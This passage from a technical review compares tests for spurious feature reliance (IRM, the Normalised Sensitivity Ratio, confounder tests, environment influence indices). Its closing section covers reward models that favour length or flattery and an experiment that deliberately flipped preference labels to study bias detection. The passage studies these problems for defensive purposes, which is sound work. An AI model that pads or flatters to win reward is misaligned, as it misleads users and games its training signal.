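| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM limited to linear classifiers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, did worse on the test environment than ordinary training did. Its constraint only tests whether rescaling the output would help, and a model that still uses colour can pass. Kamath and colleagues prove that this failure can persist even with unlimited data and infinitely many training environments.

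Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are dimensions of spurious variation. Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. For non-linear models, they construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training environments, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input from sufficiently different environments.

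A small penalty is also weak evidence that a trained model doesn't rely on shortcuts. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that when the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has a small penalty whatever features it uses.

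*DivIL* describes the opposite error, "over-invariance", in which a penalty computed on too few environments also suppresses valid features. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study on natural language inference in which IRM improved little on ordinary training. It adds that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

ICP selects variables before the final model is trained, and IRM changes the training loss. But a tester can check IRM's underlying condition on any trained model by comparing how often each output value is correct in different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this for their Colored MNIST networks. The IRM network's curves matched more closely across environments than those of the ordinarily trained network, though they diverged at extreme outputs, where there was little data. This check does not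 identify the feature responsible for a mismatch, and Yoshida and Slavakis point out that a model making random predictions would pass.

### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) is an attempt to test each feature of a trained model separately. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, combine a perturbation test with a comparison of environments. The tester needs the model and data from at least three labelled environments, one of which serves as the reference, but does not need access to the training procedure.

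For an example $x$ from environment $e$, the method replaces feature $j$ with a random value $x'_j$ of the same feature from the reference environment, and leaves the other features alone. This is called marginal replacement, because the new value ignores the rest of the input. The average size of the resulting change is the model's sensitivity to the feature in that environment:

$$s_j(e) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x_{-j},\, x'_j) - f(x)\big|, \qquad x \sim P^{e},\quad x'_j \sim P^{\text{ref}}(X_j)$$

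The NSR is the variance of this sensitivity across the other environments, divided by the square of its mean:

$$\text{NSR}_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{e\neq\text{ref}}[s_j(e)]}{\big(\operatorname{Mean}_{e\neq\text{ref}}[s_j(e)]\big)^2}$$

The squared coefficient of variation is the variance of a feature's sensitivity across environments divided by the square of its mean. It is zero when the sensitivity is the same in every environment. Vlontzos and colleagues interpret zero as causal reliance and a positive value as spurious reliance. With 12 features and five environments, the calculation took under 30 seconds for linear models and under three minutes for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

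### The linear model and the theorem

The interpretation comes from a linear model of the data, with causal features $X_C$ and spurious features $X_S$:

$$X_C \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_C, \Sigma_C), \qquad X_S = \Gamma X_C + \beta_e + \xi, \qquad Y = w_C^\top X_C + \varepsilon$$

The causal features have the same distribution in every environment, and the label $Y$ depends only on them and the noise $\varepsilon$. The spurious features correlate with the causal features through the matrix $\Gamma$, have their own noise $\xi$, and all shift by an amount $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment. For example, a measuring device might read slightly high at one hospital.

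By the theorem, the NSR for any linear predictor with non-zero weights is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one, provided that the environments do not all lie at the same distance $|\beta_e - \beta_{\text{ref}}|$ from the reference.

The proof starts from the fact that changing feature $j$ in a linear predictor changes the output by the feature's weight $\hat w_j$ times the change in the feature. The sensitivity is therefore

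$$s_j(e) = |\hat w_j|\,\delta_j(e), \qquad \delta_j(e) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|X_j^{\text{ref}} - X_j^{e}\big|$$

The displacement $\delta_j(e)$ is the average distance between a random value of the feature in the reference environment and one in environment $e$. The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the NSR, so it cancels. For a feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ whose mean lies a distance $a$ from its mean in the reference environment, the displacement is

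$$\delta(a) = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/4\sigma^2} + a\,\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\Big)$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. A causal feature has $a = 0$ in every environment, so its displacement is constant. For a spurious feature, the displacement grows with $a$, so unequal shifts give unequal displacements and a positive ratio.

Suppose that every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and that there are two environments besides the reference. If a spurious feature shifts by 1 in one and by 0.4 in the other, its displacements are about 1.40 and 1.17. Their mean is 1.286 and their variance is 0.0128, which gives a ratio of about 0.008. (This is the population variance. Dividing by one less than the number of environments, as the method does in practice, doubles the ratio to about 0.015.)

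| Feature | Model's weight | Shifts from reference | Sensitivities | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, stable | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.13 and 1.13 | 0 |
| Spurious | 1 | 1 and 0.4 | 1.40 and 1.17 | 0.008 |
| Spurious, almost unused | 0.01 | 1 and 0.4 | 0.0140 and 0.0117 | 0.008 |
| Spurious, equal shifts | 1 | 1 and −1 | 1.40 and 1.40 | 0 |
| Causal, but it shifts | 1 | 1 and 0.4 | 1.40 and 1.17 | 0.008 |

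### When the ratio fails by its own theory

Vlontzos and colleagues describe several conditions under which the NSR misses spurious features. With two environments, one is the reference, which leaves only one sensitivity, and a single value has no variance. With three or more, the ratio is still zero if all the shifts are the same size, as in the fourth row of the table. The direction of a shift doesn't affect the ratio, so the NSR misses a device that reads 1 too high at one hospital and 1 too low at another.

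Weak shifts are also a problem. When shifts are small compared with the feature's normal spread, the ratio falls with the fourth power of their size. In the example, halving the shifts to 0.5 and 0.2 lowers the ratio from 0.0077 to 0.0006. In a simulation with five environments and 2,000 examples from each, sampling noise alone added about 0.0009 to the ratio. The recommended shifts are at least as large as the feature's spread within an environment.

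A feature can also mix causal and spurious information. A blood test might depend partly on the disease and partly on how the laboratory calibrates its machine. If $\alpha$ is the feature's causal share, the ratio shrinks in proportion to $(1-\alpha)^4$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In the range that could be measured, up to $\alpha = 0.7$, the decline was slower, with an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent, a feature that is half causal would have about a sixth of the ratio of a purely spurious one. Such mixtures are probably common, and a model's reliance on the spurious part can still do harm.

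The NSR works under different conditions from the training methods, so it can detect some shifts that an IRM-style penalty misses, and vice versa. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random spurious feature scores higher than a random causal one. When $\beta$ was 1, −1 and 0 across the environments, with the last as the reference, the IRM penalty had an AUC of 1.00 and the NSR 0.47, about the same as guessing. When $\beta$ was −1, 1 and 1, the NSR had an AUC of 1.00. The IRM penalty depends on $\beta^2$, so it should have been no better than chance in this case, but it reached 0.87. The researchers attribute this to sampling noise that affected causal and spurious features differently. A high AUC in a simulation therefore doesn't prove that a method detects what it should.

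### Movement and reliance

The third row of the table shows a more basic problem with using the NSR to test reliance. The model's weight on that feature is a hundredth of the weight in the second row, yet the ratio is identical. A linear model's reliance on a feature is its weight on that feature, so a ratio that ignores the weight cannot measure reliance. Vlontzos and colleagues present ignoring the weight as an advantage, on the grounds that the NSR can then detect a spurious feature even when its weight is small. But the NSR measures how unevenly the feature's distribution moves between environments, which a tester could learn from the data without running the model.

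They say much the same when they explain the theorem, writing that the weights do not separate the two classes of feature and that the model is "merely a lens" that makes the differences between environments visible. Their significance test also fits this reading. It compares the real ratio with ratios computed after shuffling the environment labels many times. They justify the shuffling on the grounds that a causal feature has the same distribution in every environment, so the null hypothesis is about the data, not the model.

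The simulated data make the problem worse. Since the label depends only on the causal features, a least-squares regression with plenty of data gives the spurious features almost zero weight. The theorem requires non-zero weights, and sampling noise is enough to produce them. The NSR then flags features that the regression hardly uses, and the simulations count these false alarms as correct detections.

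A causal feature whose distribution shifts between environments also gets a positive ratio, as in the last row of the table. If one hospital treats older patients than another, age will look spurious even where it is a cause of the disease. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the method to settings where only the spurious features shift. Among other checks, they propose confirming that the means of the presumed causal features are stable. This check requires the tester to already have a good idea of which features are causal, which is what the method is meant to determine. ICP does not have this restriction, because it allows the inputs any distribution and requires only that their relation to the label stay fixed.

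The NSR can just as easily miss a feature that the model relies on. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every environment, and only the link between colour and label changes. The NSR of colour would therefore be about zero for a linear model that relied entirely on colour. The same problem could arise in the NSR paper's opening example, where a model predicts which patients will return to hospital with 88% accuracy at one hospital and 62% at another. Its accuracy drops because it has learned to use the day of the week, and a weekend policy at the first hospital concentrated severe cases on certain days. If both hospitals admit similar numbers of patients on each day, the distribution of days hardly changes between them, and the NSR would miss the shortcut.

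The theorem does not cover non-linear models, where a different kind of error can arise. Suppose a model multiplies a causal feature by a spurious one. Replacing the causal feature then changes the output more in environments where the spurious feature is large, so the causal feature gets a positive ratio even though its distribution is stable.

The average sensitivity, which the method computes along the way, is more informative about reliance than the NSR. If a feature has high sensitivity and a high NSR, the model uses it and it varies between environments, so it is worth inspecting more closely. A feature with a high NSR but negligible sensitivity can usually be ignored.

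### Simulations and real data

In simulations that satisfied the theorem's conditions, with at least five environments and shifts at least as large as the normal spread, the NSR separated causal from spurious features perfectly in all 30 random runs. It also failed where the theory predicted. With three environments at $\beta$ = 0, 1 and −1, the AUC was 0.58 or lower, and changing the −1 to −0.4 raised it to 1.00. These results confirm the algebra, but they come from data built to match the assumptions.

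Vlontzos and colleagues also applied the NSR to two linear regressions, two tree-based models and a neural network, all trained on the same kind of simulated data. The AUC was at least 0.992 for all five, and the rankings of features agreed moderately well between models. They conclude that the signal comes from the environments and not from the model. That is a weakness in a test of reliance, because different models trained on the same data can rely on different features, as BERT and RoBERTa did on MNLI, and a test should detect the difference. Vlontzos and colleagues also set the random forest's options so that the causal features would not dominate its decisions, since it might otherwise have made too little use of the spurious ones.

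The real data came from a bicycle-hire scheme and wine ratings. For the bicycles, the task was to predict demand from 12 features, with five groups of months as the environments. Drawing on earlier work, Vlontzos and colleagues counted eight features as causal, including temperature, humidity and hour of the day, and the other four (season, month, weekday and year) as spurious. They ranked the features from most to least stable and measured precision, the share of the top seven that were causal. For wine, six of the 11 features counted as causal.

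| Method | Bicycles: precision | Bicycles: AUC | Wine: precision | Wine: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR, linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| NSR, SHAP values | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| NSR, permutation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| NSR, combined ranking | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Random order | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The "SHAP values" and "permutation" versions replace sensitivity with other measures of a feature's importance in a random forest. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the number of causal features, which is 8 of 12 for bicycles and 6 of 11 for wine. The best bicycle result is therefore only 8 percentage points above chance. The paper compares it with LASSO, a regression method that selects features, whose precision of 0.58 was below chance.

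The paper also reports that the method placed six of the eight causal features in the top seven. That would be a precision of 0.86, whereas a precision of 0.75 corresponds to an average of 5.25 causal features in the top seven. The paper says the significance test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly, with four false negatives and no false positives, but four errors leave only eight correct. Calling every feature causal would also get eight right. If a false negative means a spurious feature that the test failed to flag, the test missed all four spurious features.

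Temperature illustrates the problem with causes that shift between environments. It counts as causal, but its average differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between the groups of months, so under the method's theory it should look spurious. Weekday should look causal, because each day of the week is about equally common in any group of months. A good score on these data would therefore depend partly on the method not behaving as its theory predicts.

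The wine results are close to chance for every version. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute this to small environments, some with only 425 wines. The choice of environments may also have contributed, because they grouped the wines by colour and density. Density depends on alcohol and sugar, so the groups will differ in both, whether or not these affect quality.

Even a perfect score on either dataset would not have shown that the NSR detects reliance, because the reference answers list the features that cause demand or quality, not the features the trained model uses. Testing for reliance would require models with known weights or known shortcuts. The paper's further comparisons on the bicycle data, which drop the normalisation or change the random forest's settings, use the same reference answers.

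### Testing dependence on the site itself

A tester who suspects that a model has picked up on the data's source can test for this directly, without choosing a feature. The obvious approach is to check whether the predictions $\hat y$ correlate with the site $c$. But if one hospital has more ill patients than another, even a perfect model's predictions will correlate with the hospital. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore asks whether the predictions depend on the site among people with the same true label $y$. The null hypothesis of his partial confounder test is

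$$\hat y \perp c \mid y$$

The test has four steps:

1. Estimate how the site depends on the label.
2. Shuffle the site labels many times, in a way that preserves this dependence. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is close to shuffling sites separately among the ill and the healthy.
3. Measure how well the site explains the predictions ($R^2$, the share of variance explained), for the real sites and for each shuffled copy.
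4. Take the share of shuffled copies with an $R^2$ at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value.

The test does not require retraining the model and makes no assumption about the distribution of its predictions. It needs a reasonable estimate of how the site depends on the label, since no test of this kind can work for every distribution. Simpler alternatives, such as a partial rank correlation, produced too many false positives in simulations when the relationships were slightly non-linear. The same method works for other suspected confounders, including continuous ones such as age. In 94–100% of simulated datasets with 1,000 participants, it detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in predictions.

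Spisak applied the test to models that diagnosed autism from brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. The centre explained only 1.9% of the variance in the true diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the predictions (p < 0.0001). He then tried two common corrections for differences between centres. After ComBat, a standard harmonisation method, the centre still explained 5% of the variance in predictions, and the test still detected a dependence (p = 0.009). When he regressed the centre out of each feature instead, the test detected no dependence (p = 1.0). Both corrections raised the model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, so the differences between centres had apparently been reducing its accuracy.

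A p-value of 1.0 means that practically every shuffled copy explained the predictions at least as well as the real centres did. Chance alone would normally produce a value nearer the middle, so the regression may have left the predictions less associated with the centre than an unbiased model's would be. The test would not flag this because it detects only unusually strong associations.

Before correction, movement in the scanner explained 11.1% of the variance in the predictions, again with a p-value below 0.0001. Both corrections removed any detectable dependence on movement, but this time the AUC fell slightly, to 0.69 or 0.70. This drop would be expected if the model had used movement as a clue to the diagnosis, although the corrections may also have removed some information about the brain.

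Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions carry no information about the label beyond what the confounder provides. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, which used both tests on UK Biobank data, explains that a small p-value is evidence of bias in the partial test, but in the full test it is evidence that the confounder does not entirely drive the model.

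Rejecting the null hypothesis of the partial test does not prove that a model uses a spurious feature. If one centre recruits people with more pronounced autism, a model that uses only relevant differences in the brain will give higher scores to autistic people there, and the test will detect a dependence on the centre. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about training methods that force a model's outputs to match across environments for each label. Such methods could work on Colored MNIST, because the digits have the same distribution in every environment, but would fail if that distribution varied between environments.

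A model can also pass the test while relying on a feature that becomes unreliable in a new environment. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs an example, retold here in medical terms. People are ill when the true level of some substance in their blood is above zero. The machine at hospital A reads 1 too high, and the one at hospital B reads 2 too high. By coincidence, patients at A have true levels 1 higher than those at B, so the readings look the same at both hospitals: 2 to 4 for the ill and −1 to 1 for the healthy. A model that diagnoses illness when the reading exceeds 1.5 is always right at both, and its predictions for patients with the same true condition do not depend on the hospital. At a third hospital with an accurate machine, where ill patients have levels spread evenly from 0 to 2, the same model misses three-quarters of them.

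## Comparing the influence of whole environments on a model

We can also use environments to estimate how a trained model would change if one of them had slightly more weight. If pasture is more common in cow pictures from one country than in those from another, extra weight on the first country should make a model that uses pasture rely on it more, and extra weight on the second should have the opposite effect. A model that uses only the animal's shape should respond the same way to both changes. Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2021 by applying the influence function to a whole environment instead of a single training example.

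### From one example to one environment

The method divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of hidden features, and a head, which turns those features into a prediction. Let $\gamma$ be the head's parameters, $L$ the total training loss (including any penalty) and $\ell_e$ the average loss in environment $e$. Giving $\ell_e$ a small extra weight $\delta$, with the extractor held fixed, moves the head at the rate

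$$I_e = \frac{d\hat\gamma}{d\delta} = -H_\gamma^{-1}\,\nabla_\gamma\, \ell_e$$

where $H_\gamma$ is the Hessian of $L$ for the head's parameters only. This is the formula for a single example, with the environment's average gradient in place of the example's.

Restricting the calculation to the head greatly reduces the computation, but Ye and colleagues also do it because changes in the head could be misleading if the whole network could adjust. For example, extra weight on an environment might make the extractor shrink its signal for grass a lot while the head's weight on that signal rose a little. The model would then use grass less, but would appear to use it more if we looked only at the head.

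Each $I_e$ is a list of numbers, one for each parameter in the head. The index is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix across environments:

$$V = \ln \lambda_{\max}\big(\operatorname{Cov}_e(I_e)\big)$$

The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the influences along the direction in which they differ most. A low index means every environment would change the head in nearly the same way.

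### A one-parameter case

In a simple example, the head has one parameter, the slope $\gamma$ in $y = \gamma z$, and the hidden feature $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both of two equally large environments. The best slope is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so training on both gives 0.75. With squared error, the influence of an environment is its best slope minus the model's slope. The influences are therefore +0.15 and −0.15, with a variance of 0.0225 and an index of about −3.8.

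| Case | Best slopes | Model's slope | Influences | Variance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both environments | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.15 and −0.15 | 0.0225 | −3.8 |
| Same link in both | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| Slope set to zero | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | +0.9 and +0.6 | 0.0225 | −3.8 |
| Feature halved in scale | 1.8 and 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.09 | −2.4 |

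The third row shows that a head ignoring the feature gets the same index as one that uses it, because the model's slope shifts both influences equally and drops out of the variance. The index can therefore detect that an unstable feature has reached the head, but it cannot measure how much the head relies on it. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio has a similar weakness because it does not depend on the weight either.

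The weight given to each environment does matter if the environments differ in how noisy the spurious feature is. Ye and colleagues give a variant of the three-variable example in which the cause is the core feature, the effect is the spurious one, and the variance of the noise in the spurious feature depends on the environment. If that variance is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, ordinary training puts a weight of 2/3 on the core feature and 1/3 on the spurious one. Giving the less noisy environment more weight would move the head towards the spurious feature, and giving the other more weight would move it away. The index is about −3.7. A model that uses only the core feature has an index of −∞ because the two environments have equal influences on it. Those influences are not zero, since adding the spurious feature would lower the loss in both environments, so the method looks at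 the differences between influences and not at their size.

### The shuffled baseline

With real data the index is never −∞, because sampling noise alone makes environments differ. The index also changes with the scale of the hidden features, even when the model's outputs stay the same, as the last row of the table shows. A raw value therefore means little. Ye and colleagues compute a baseline for each model by pooling all the data, randomly splitting them into the same number of artificial environments, and recalculating the index.

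If each environment in the one-parameter case has 1,000 examples and the label noise has a variance of 0.5, the influences of two random groups would have a variance of about 0.0003 on average, which corresponds to an index of about −8. The real index of −3.8 is far higher. Halving the scale of the feature would raise both indices by the same amount, so the gap between them is a fairer basis for comparing models than the index itself.

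A large gap means that the head receives features whose relation to the label changes between environments. If there is no gap, the model may have avoided such features or the environments may hardly differ, and the index doesn't show which. When an ordinarily trained model has no gap, Ye and colleagues recommend collecting more environments rather than switching to another training method. They don't say how large a gap has to be to count as large. A tester could shuffle many times and compute a p-value, as in the partial confounder test, though with enough data even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

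### The same gradients in the invariance penalty

The IRM penalty also uses the gradient of each environment's loss. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) writes the penalty as the average squared length of these gradients across environments, and compares it with gradient matching, a family of training methods that penalise each gradient's distance from their average. Once ordinary training has converged, the average gradient is zero, so the two penalties are equal. The index corrects the same gradients for curvature and keeps only the direction in which they disagree most, whereas gradient matching adds up the disagreement in all directions.

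Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, spell out what such a gradient contains. For the weight that connects hidden feature $q$ to class $p$, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{p,q}} = (\hat y_p - y_p)\,z_q$$

or the prediction error times the feature. The index therefore depends on how errors go together with hidden features in each environment. This lets it detect the shortcut in Colored MNIST, which the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio misses, because the errors of a model that uses colour change between environments even though the share of red images does not.

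The formula also shows why the index does not identify the spurious feature. In the linear case above, the direction of greatest disagreement points from the core input to the spurious one, so a tester could identify the spurious input from it. In a deep network, that direction is a mixture of hundreds of hidden features, none of which has to correspond to grass or colour. Taking the eigenvalue also discards the direction.

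A model's errors can differ between environments even if it doesn't rely on spurious features. For example, if one hospital has many more ill patients than another, a model that uses only core features will tend to underestimate illness at the first and overestimate it at the second, which raises the index. Unequal class proportions also disrupt methods based on these gradients. When Hemati and colleagues made each training environment of Colored MNIST 95% one class, the accuracy of IRM in the test environment fell from 65.6% to 14.3%.

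### Experiments with known shortcuts

Ye and colleagues first checked the index on simulated linear data, where they could compare each model's weights with the correct ones. They used five environments of 1,000 examples each and repeated the experiment 500 times. REx is a training method that penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Training | Index | Squared error in core weights | Squared weight on spurious inputs |
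|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| IRM | 5.3 | 0.382 | 0.109 |
| REx | 1.3 | 0.042 | 0.033 |

The order is right, and it is a direct check against reliance, though on only three kinds of model.

The next experiment used Colored MNIST with five training environments, in which colour disagreed with the label at rates of

$$0.2-2x,\quad 0.2-x,\quad 0.2,\quad 0.2+x,\quad 0.2+2x$$

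They trained 501 ordinary models, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 in equal steps. The correlation between $x$ and the index was 0.987.

This is strong evidence that the index measures how much the environments differ, which is what the experiment was meant to test, but it is no evidence that the index measures reliance. The five rates average 0.2 for every $x$, so the pooled data had the same composition every time. Ordinary training uses only the pooled data, so all 501 models should have relied on colour to about the same extent. Only the division of the images into environments changed, and at $x = 0$ the index has nothing to detect, even though the model uses colour as heavily as the others.

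In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues did vary the models, training them with IRM and with REx at five penalty strengths, 400 models for each, on either two or five environments. All the models did well on the environments they had seen. The correlation between the index and accuracy in the worst possible environment was −0.975 and −0.976 for REx, and −0.84 and −0.95 for IRM. So among models that seemed equally accurate on familiar data, those with a lower index were generally more accurate when the colours changed.

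Accuracy on one extra environment was a worse guide for choosing the penalty strength. With training rates of 0 and 0.1 and a test environment at 0.3, selecting by this accuracy gave a penalty strength of 50, which produced models that did worse than guessing in the worst case.

The correlations probably make the index look somewhat better than it is. They pool models from five penalty strengths, so they mostly reflect differences between settings and may be of little use for comparing two models trained in the same way. The Hessian in the formula also includes the penalty. As the penalty grows, the inverse Hessian shrinks towards zero (the paper's proof for the linear case uses this), which lowers the index even if the model stays the same. Comparing each model with its own shuffled baseline should remove part of this effect, but the correlations use the raw index.

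Ye and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no gradients, the conditional mutual information between environment and label given the model's prediction. This is how much information the environment adds about the label once the prediction is known. Calculated exactly, it correlated with worst-case accuracy at about −0.99, a stronger correlation than the index achieved. But a standard estimator, which a tester would need for harder tasks, gave correlations of −0.08 and −0.12 on the same problem. For a yes-or-no task with a few large environments, the exact version looks like the better choice.

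### The test on photographs

VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09) that share a set of labels. Ye and colleagues treated each dataset as an environment, trained models on the first three, and used the index to predict which models would do best once SUN09 was included. They ran each of four training methods at least 12 times with default settings. Mixup trains on blends of pictures from different environments, and group DRO minimises the loss in the worst environment.

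| Training | Mean accuracy, seen datasets | Lowest, seen datasets | Lowest of all four | Index | Compared with shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 73.6% | 62.8% | 1.85 | About equal |
| Mixup | 84.2% | 74.4% | 63.9% | 2.58 | About equal |
| Group DRO | 80.7% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 5.09 | Clearly higher |
| IRM | 45.1% | 41.2% | 31.3% | 7.62 | Not compared |

They ruled out IRM because it did badly even on familiar data. Of the other three methods, they correctly predicted that ordinary training and Mixup would beat group DRO. But ranking all four methods by mean accuracy on the seen datasets gives the same order, with similar gaps, so the index added nothing here. When they held out LabelMe instead, group DRO had a far higher index than ordinary training (4.85 against 1.91) but almost the same lowest accuracy (61.6% against 61.5%).

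The ranking may not be stable. Hemati and colleagues list VLCS results from a standard benchmark that tunes each method's settings, where average accuracy was 77.9% for group DRO, 77.7% for Mixup, 77.2% for ordinary training and 76.3% for IRM. Default settings probably caused much of the difference between methods that the index had to predict in the original comparison.

The index was a better test than the invariance penalty. The IRM models had an average penalty of zero, the best of the four training methods, because training had pushed it down, but they were right less than half the time. Mixup's penalty was about 46 times that of ordinary training, although the two were about equally accurate.

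A more serious problem is that ordinary training counted as stable, with an index no higher than its baseline, but accuracy fell from a mean of 83% to a minimum of 63%. Compared with the lowest accuracy on a seen dataset, 73.6%, the fall is still large, at 11 points. Ye and colleagues had expected accuracy to be "relatively high", though they add that only more environments could raise it much further.

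The fall in accuracy does not prove that the models relied on a shortcut. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes two ways new data can differ, and finds that one or the other dominates in most datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines them as correlation shift, where spurious correlations change or reverse, and diversity shift, where the inputs come from a region that training did not cover but the process behind the data is the same. Hemati and colleagues treat Colored MNIST as an example of correlation shift and VLCS as an example of diversity shift. If SUN09 simply contains unfamiliar scenes, a model with no shortcut would lose accuracy on it too. A low index therefore does not show that a model will be accurate on new data, even if the index was correct about the features.

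In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 ordinary models on VLCS and two other collections. Models with the same accuracy on seen environments varied widely in accuracy on unseen ones. Several measures predicted these differences fairly well, including one based on the Fisher information, which is closely related to the gradients in the index. But their approach assumes that the tester has unlabelled examples from the new environment.

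### Features that never vary

Like other comparisons of environments, the index can't detect a spurious feature whose link to the label is the same in every observed environment. Shuffling doesn't help, because in that case the real environments differ no more than random groups do. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and call asking a model to avoid such features "somehow unrealistic". *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) reports a related failure in training methods. On Colored MNIST, most of the methods tested made the hidden features similar across the training environments, but the features still differed in the new environment.

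Theoretical results about missing environments have to rely on assumptions about them. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in a new environment, provided that it is a mixture of the observed ones, and they list this condition as a limitation. In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) introduce an "expansion function" that describes how much a feature's variation can grow between the training environments and the rest. They also derive a model selection rule that outperformed the usual rules on benchmarks. However, a feature that does not vary at all in training provides no variation to extrapolate from.

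*Eigen-Value* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of single examples, rather than whole environments, for robustness. It uses the covariance of the training data and needs no data from other environments. The method assumes that the relation between input and label stays fixed, so it does not address spurious correlations that stop holding in a new environment.

The most relevant extension, *Explore the Influential Samples in Domain Generalization* (Wu, 2023), looks for exceptions inside the environments. Wu gives the example of a dataset in which most dogs are black, in both photographs and paintings. Comparing photographs with paintings cannot show that colour is spurious, but a few white dogs could. Wu estimates how much the invariance penalty in the other environments changes when one training example is given slightly more weight. Wu then moves the examples with a large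 effect into a new environment, where the link between black and "dog" no longer holds, and restarts training. This improved three existing training methods on four collections, including VLCS.

In a test on pictures of dogs, Wu's ranking picked out dogs in unusual colours but also dogs in unusual poses, so someone still has to look at the pictures and work out what sets them apart. The ranking also works only if the data contains exceptions, because if every dog in every environment is black, no reweighting of the training data can separate the colour from the animal.

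## Testing reward models for reliance on length and flattery

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model relies on length or flattery, the language model learns to pad its answers or to flatter the user.

Reliance on length or flattery is harder to test than reliance on a coloured patch. Flattery has no fixed words that a tester could delete. Both features also correlate with real quality, because thorough answers tend to be longer and agreeing with users is correct when they are right. Preference data usually lack labels that divide them into environments.

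The training data consist of a prompt $x$ and two answers, of which a person preferred one ($y^+$) to the other ($y^-$). The reward model $r$ is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on each pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer $y^+$. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, so a tester should compare answers to the same prompt.

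Length predicts the label in such data. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a collection of human judgments, an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival won 73% of the time. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, and the figure does not measure what any reward model learned from these judgments.

### Tracing a bias to preference labels

Influence scores can help find the human judgments that push a reward model towards a bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* by deliberately corrupting labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of judgments about which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. They made the longer answer the preferred one in a fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. For a second dataset, two language models rated each answer from 1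 to 5 for sycophancy, meaning how far it flattered or agreed with the user. The researchers flipped the label when the preferred answer was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B, an open language model.

Min and colleagues measured each training pair's influence on the loss over a set of validation pairs chosen to oppose the bias. For length, these were 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one. A training pair that makes the model score long answers higher should raise the loss on the length set. The researchers estimated these effects with DataInf on compressed gradients and flagged the training pairs that raised the loss most.

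The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a random flipped pair gets a higher score than a random unflipped one.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

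Influence also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro at the same false positive rate, though only slightly more than GPT-4o on length.

None of these baselines used length. A rule that flags every pair whose preferred answer is the longer one would catch all the flipped labels in the length experiment. If the training pairs resemble the validation pairs, it would also flag about 61% of the other pairs, for an AUC of about 0.70. Influence therefore did better than this rule would, but by a smaller margin than over the baselines in the table.

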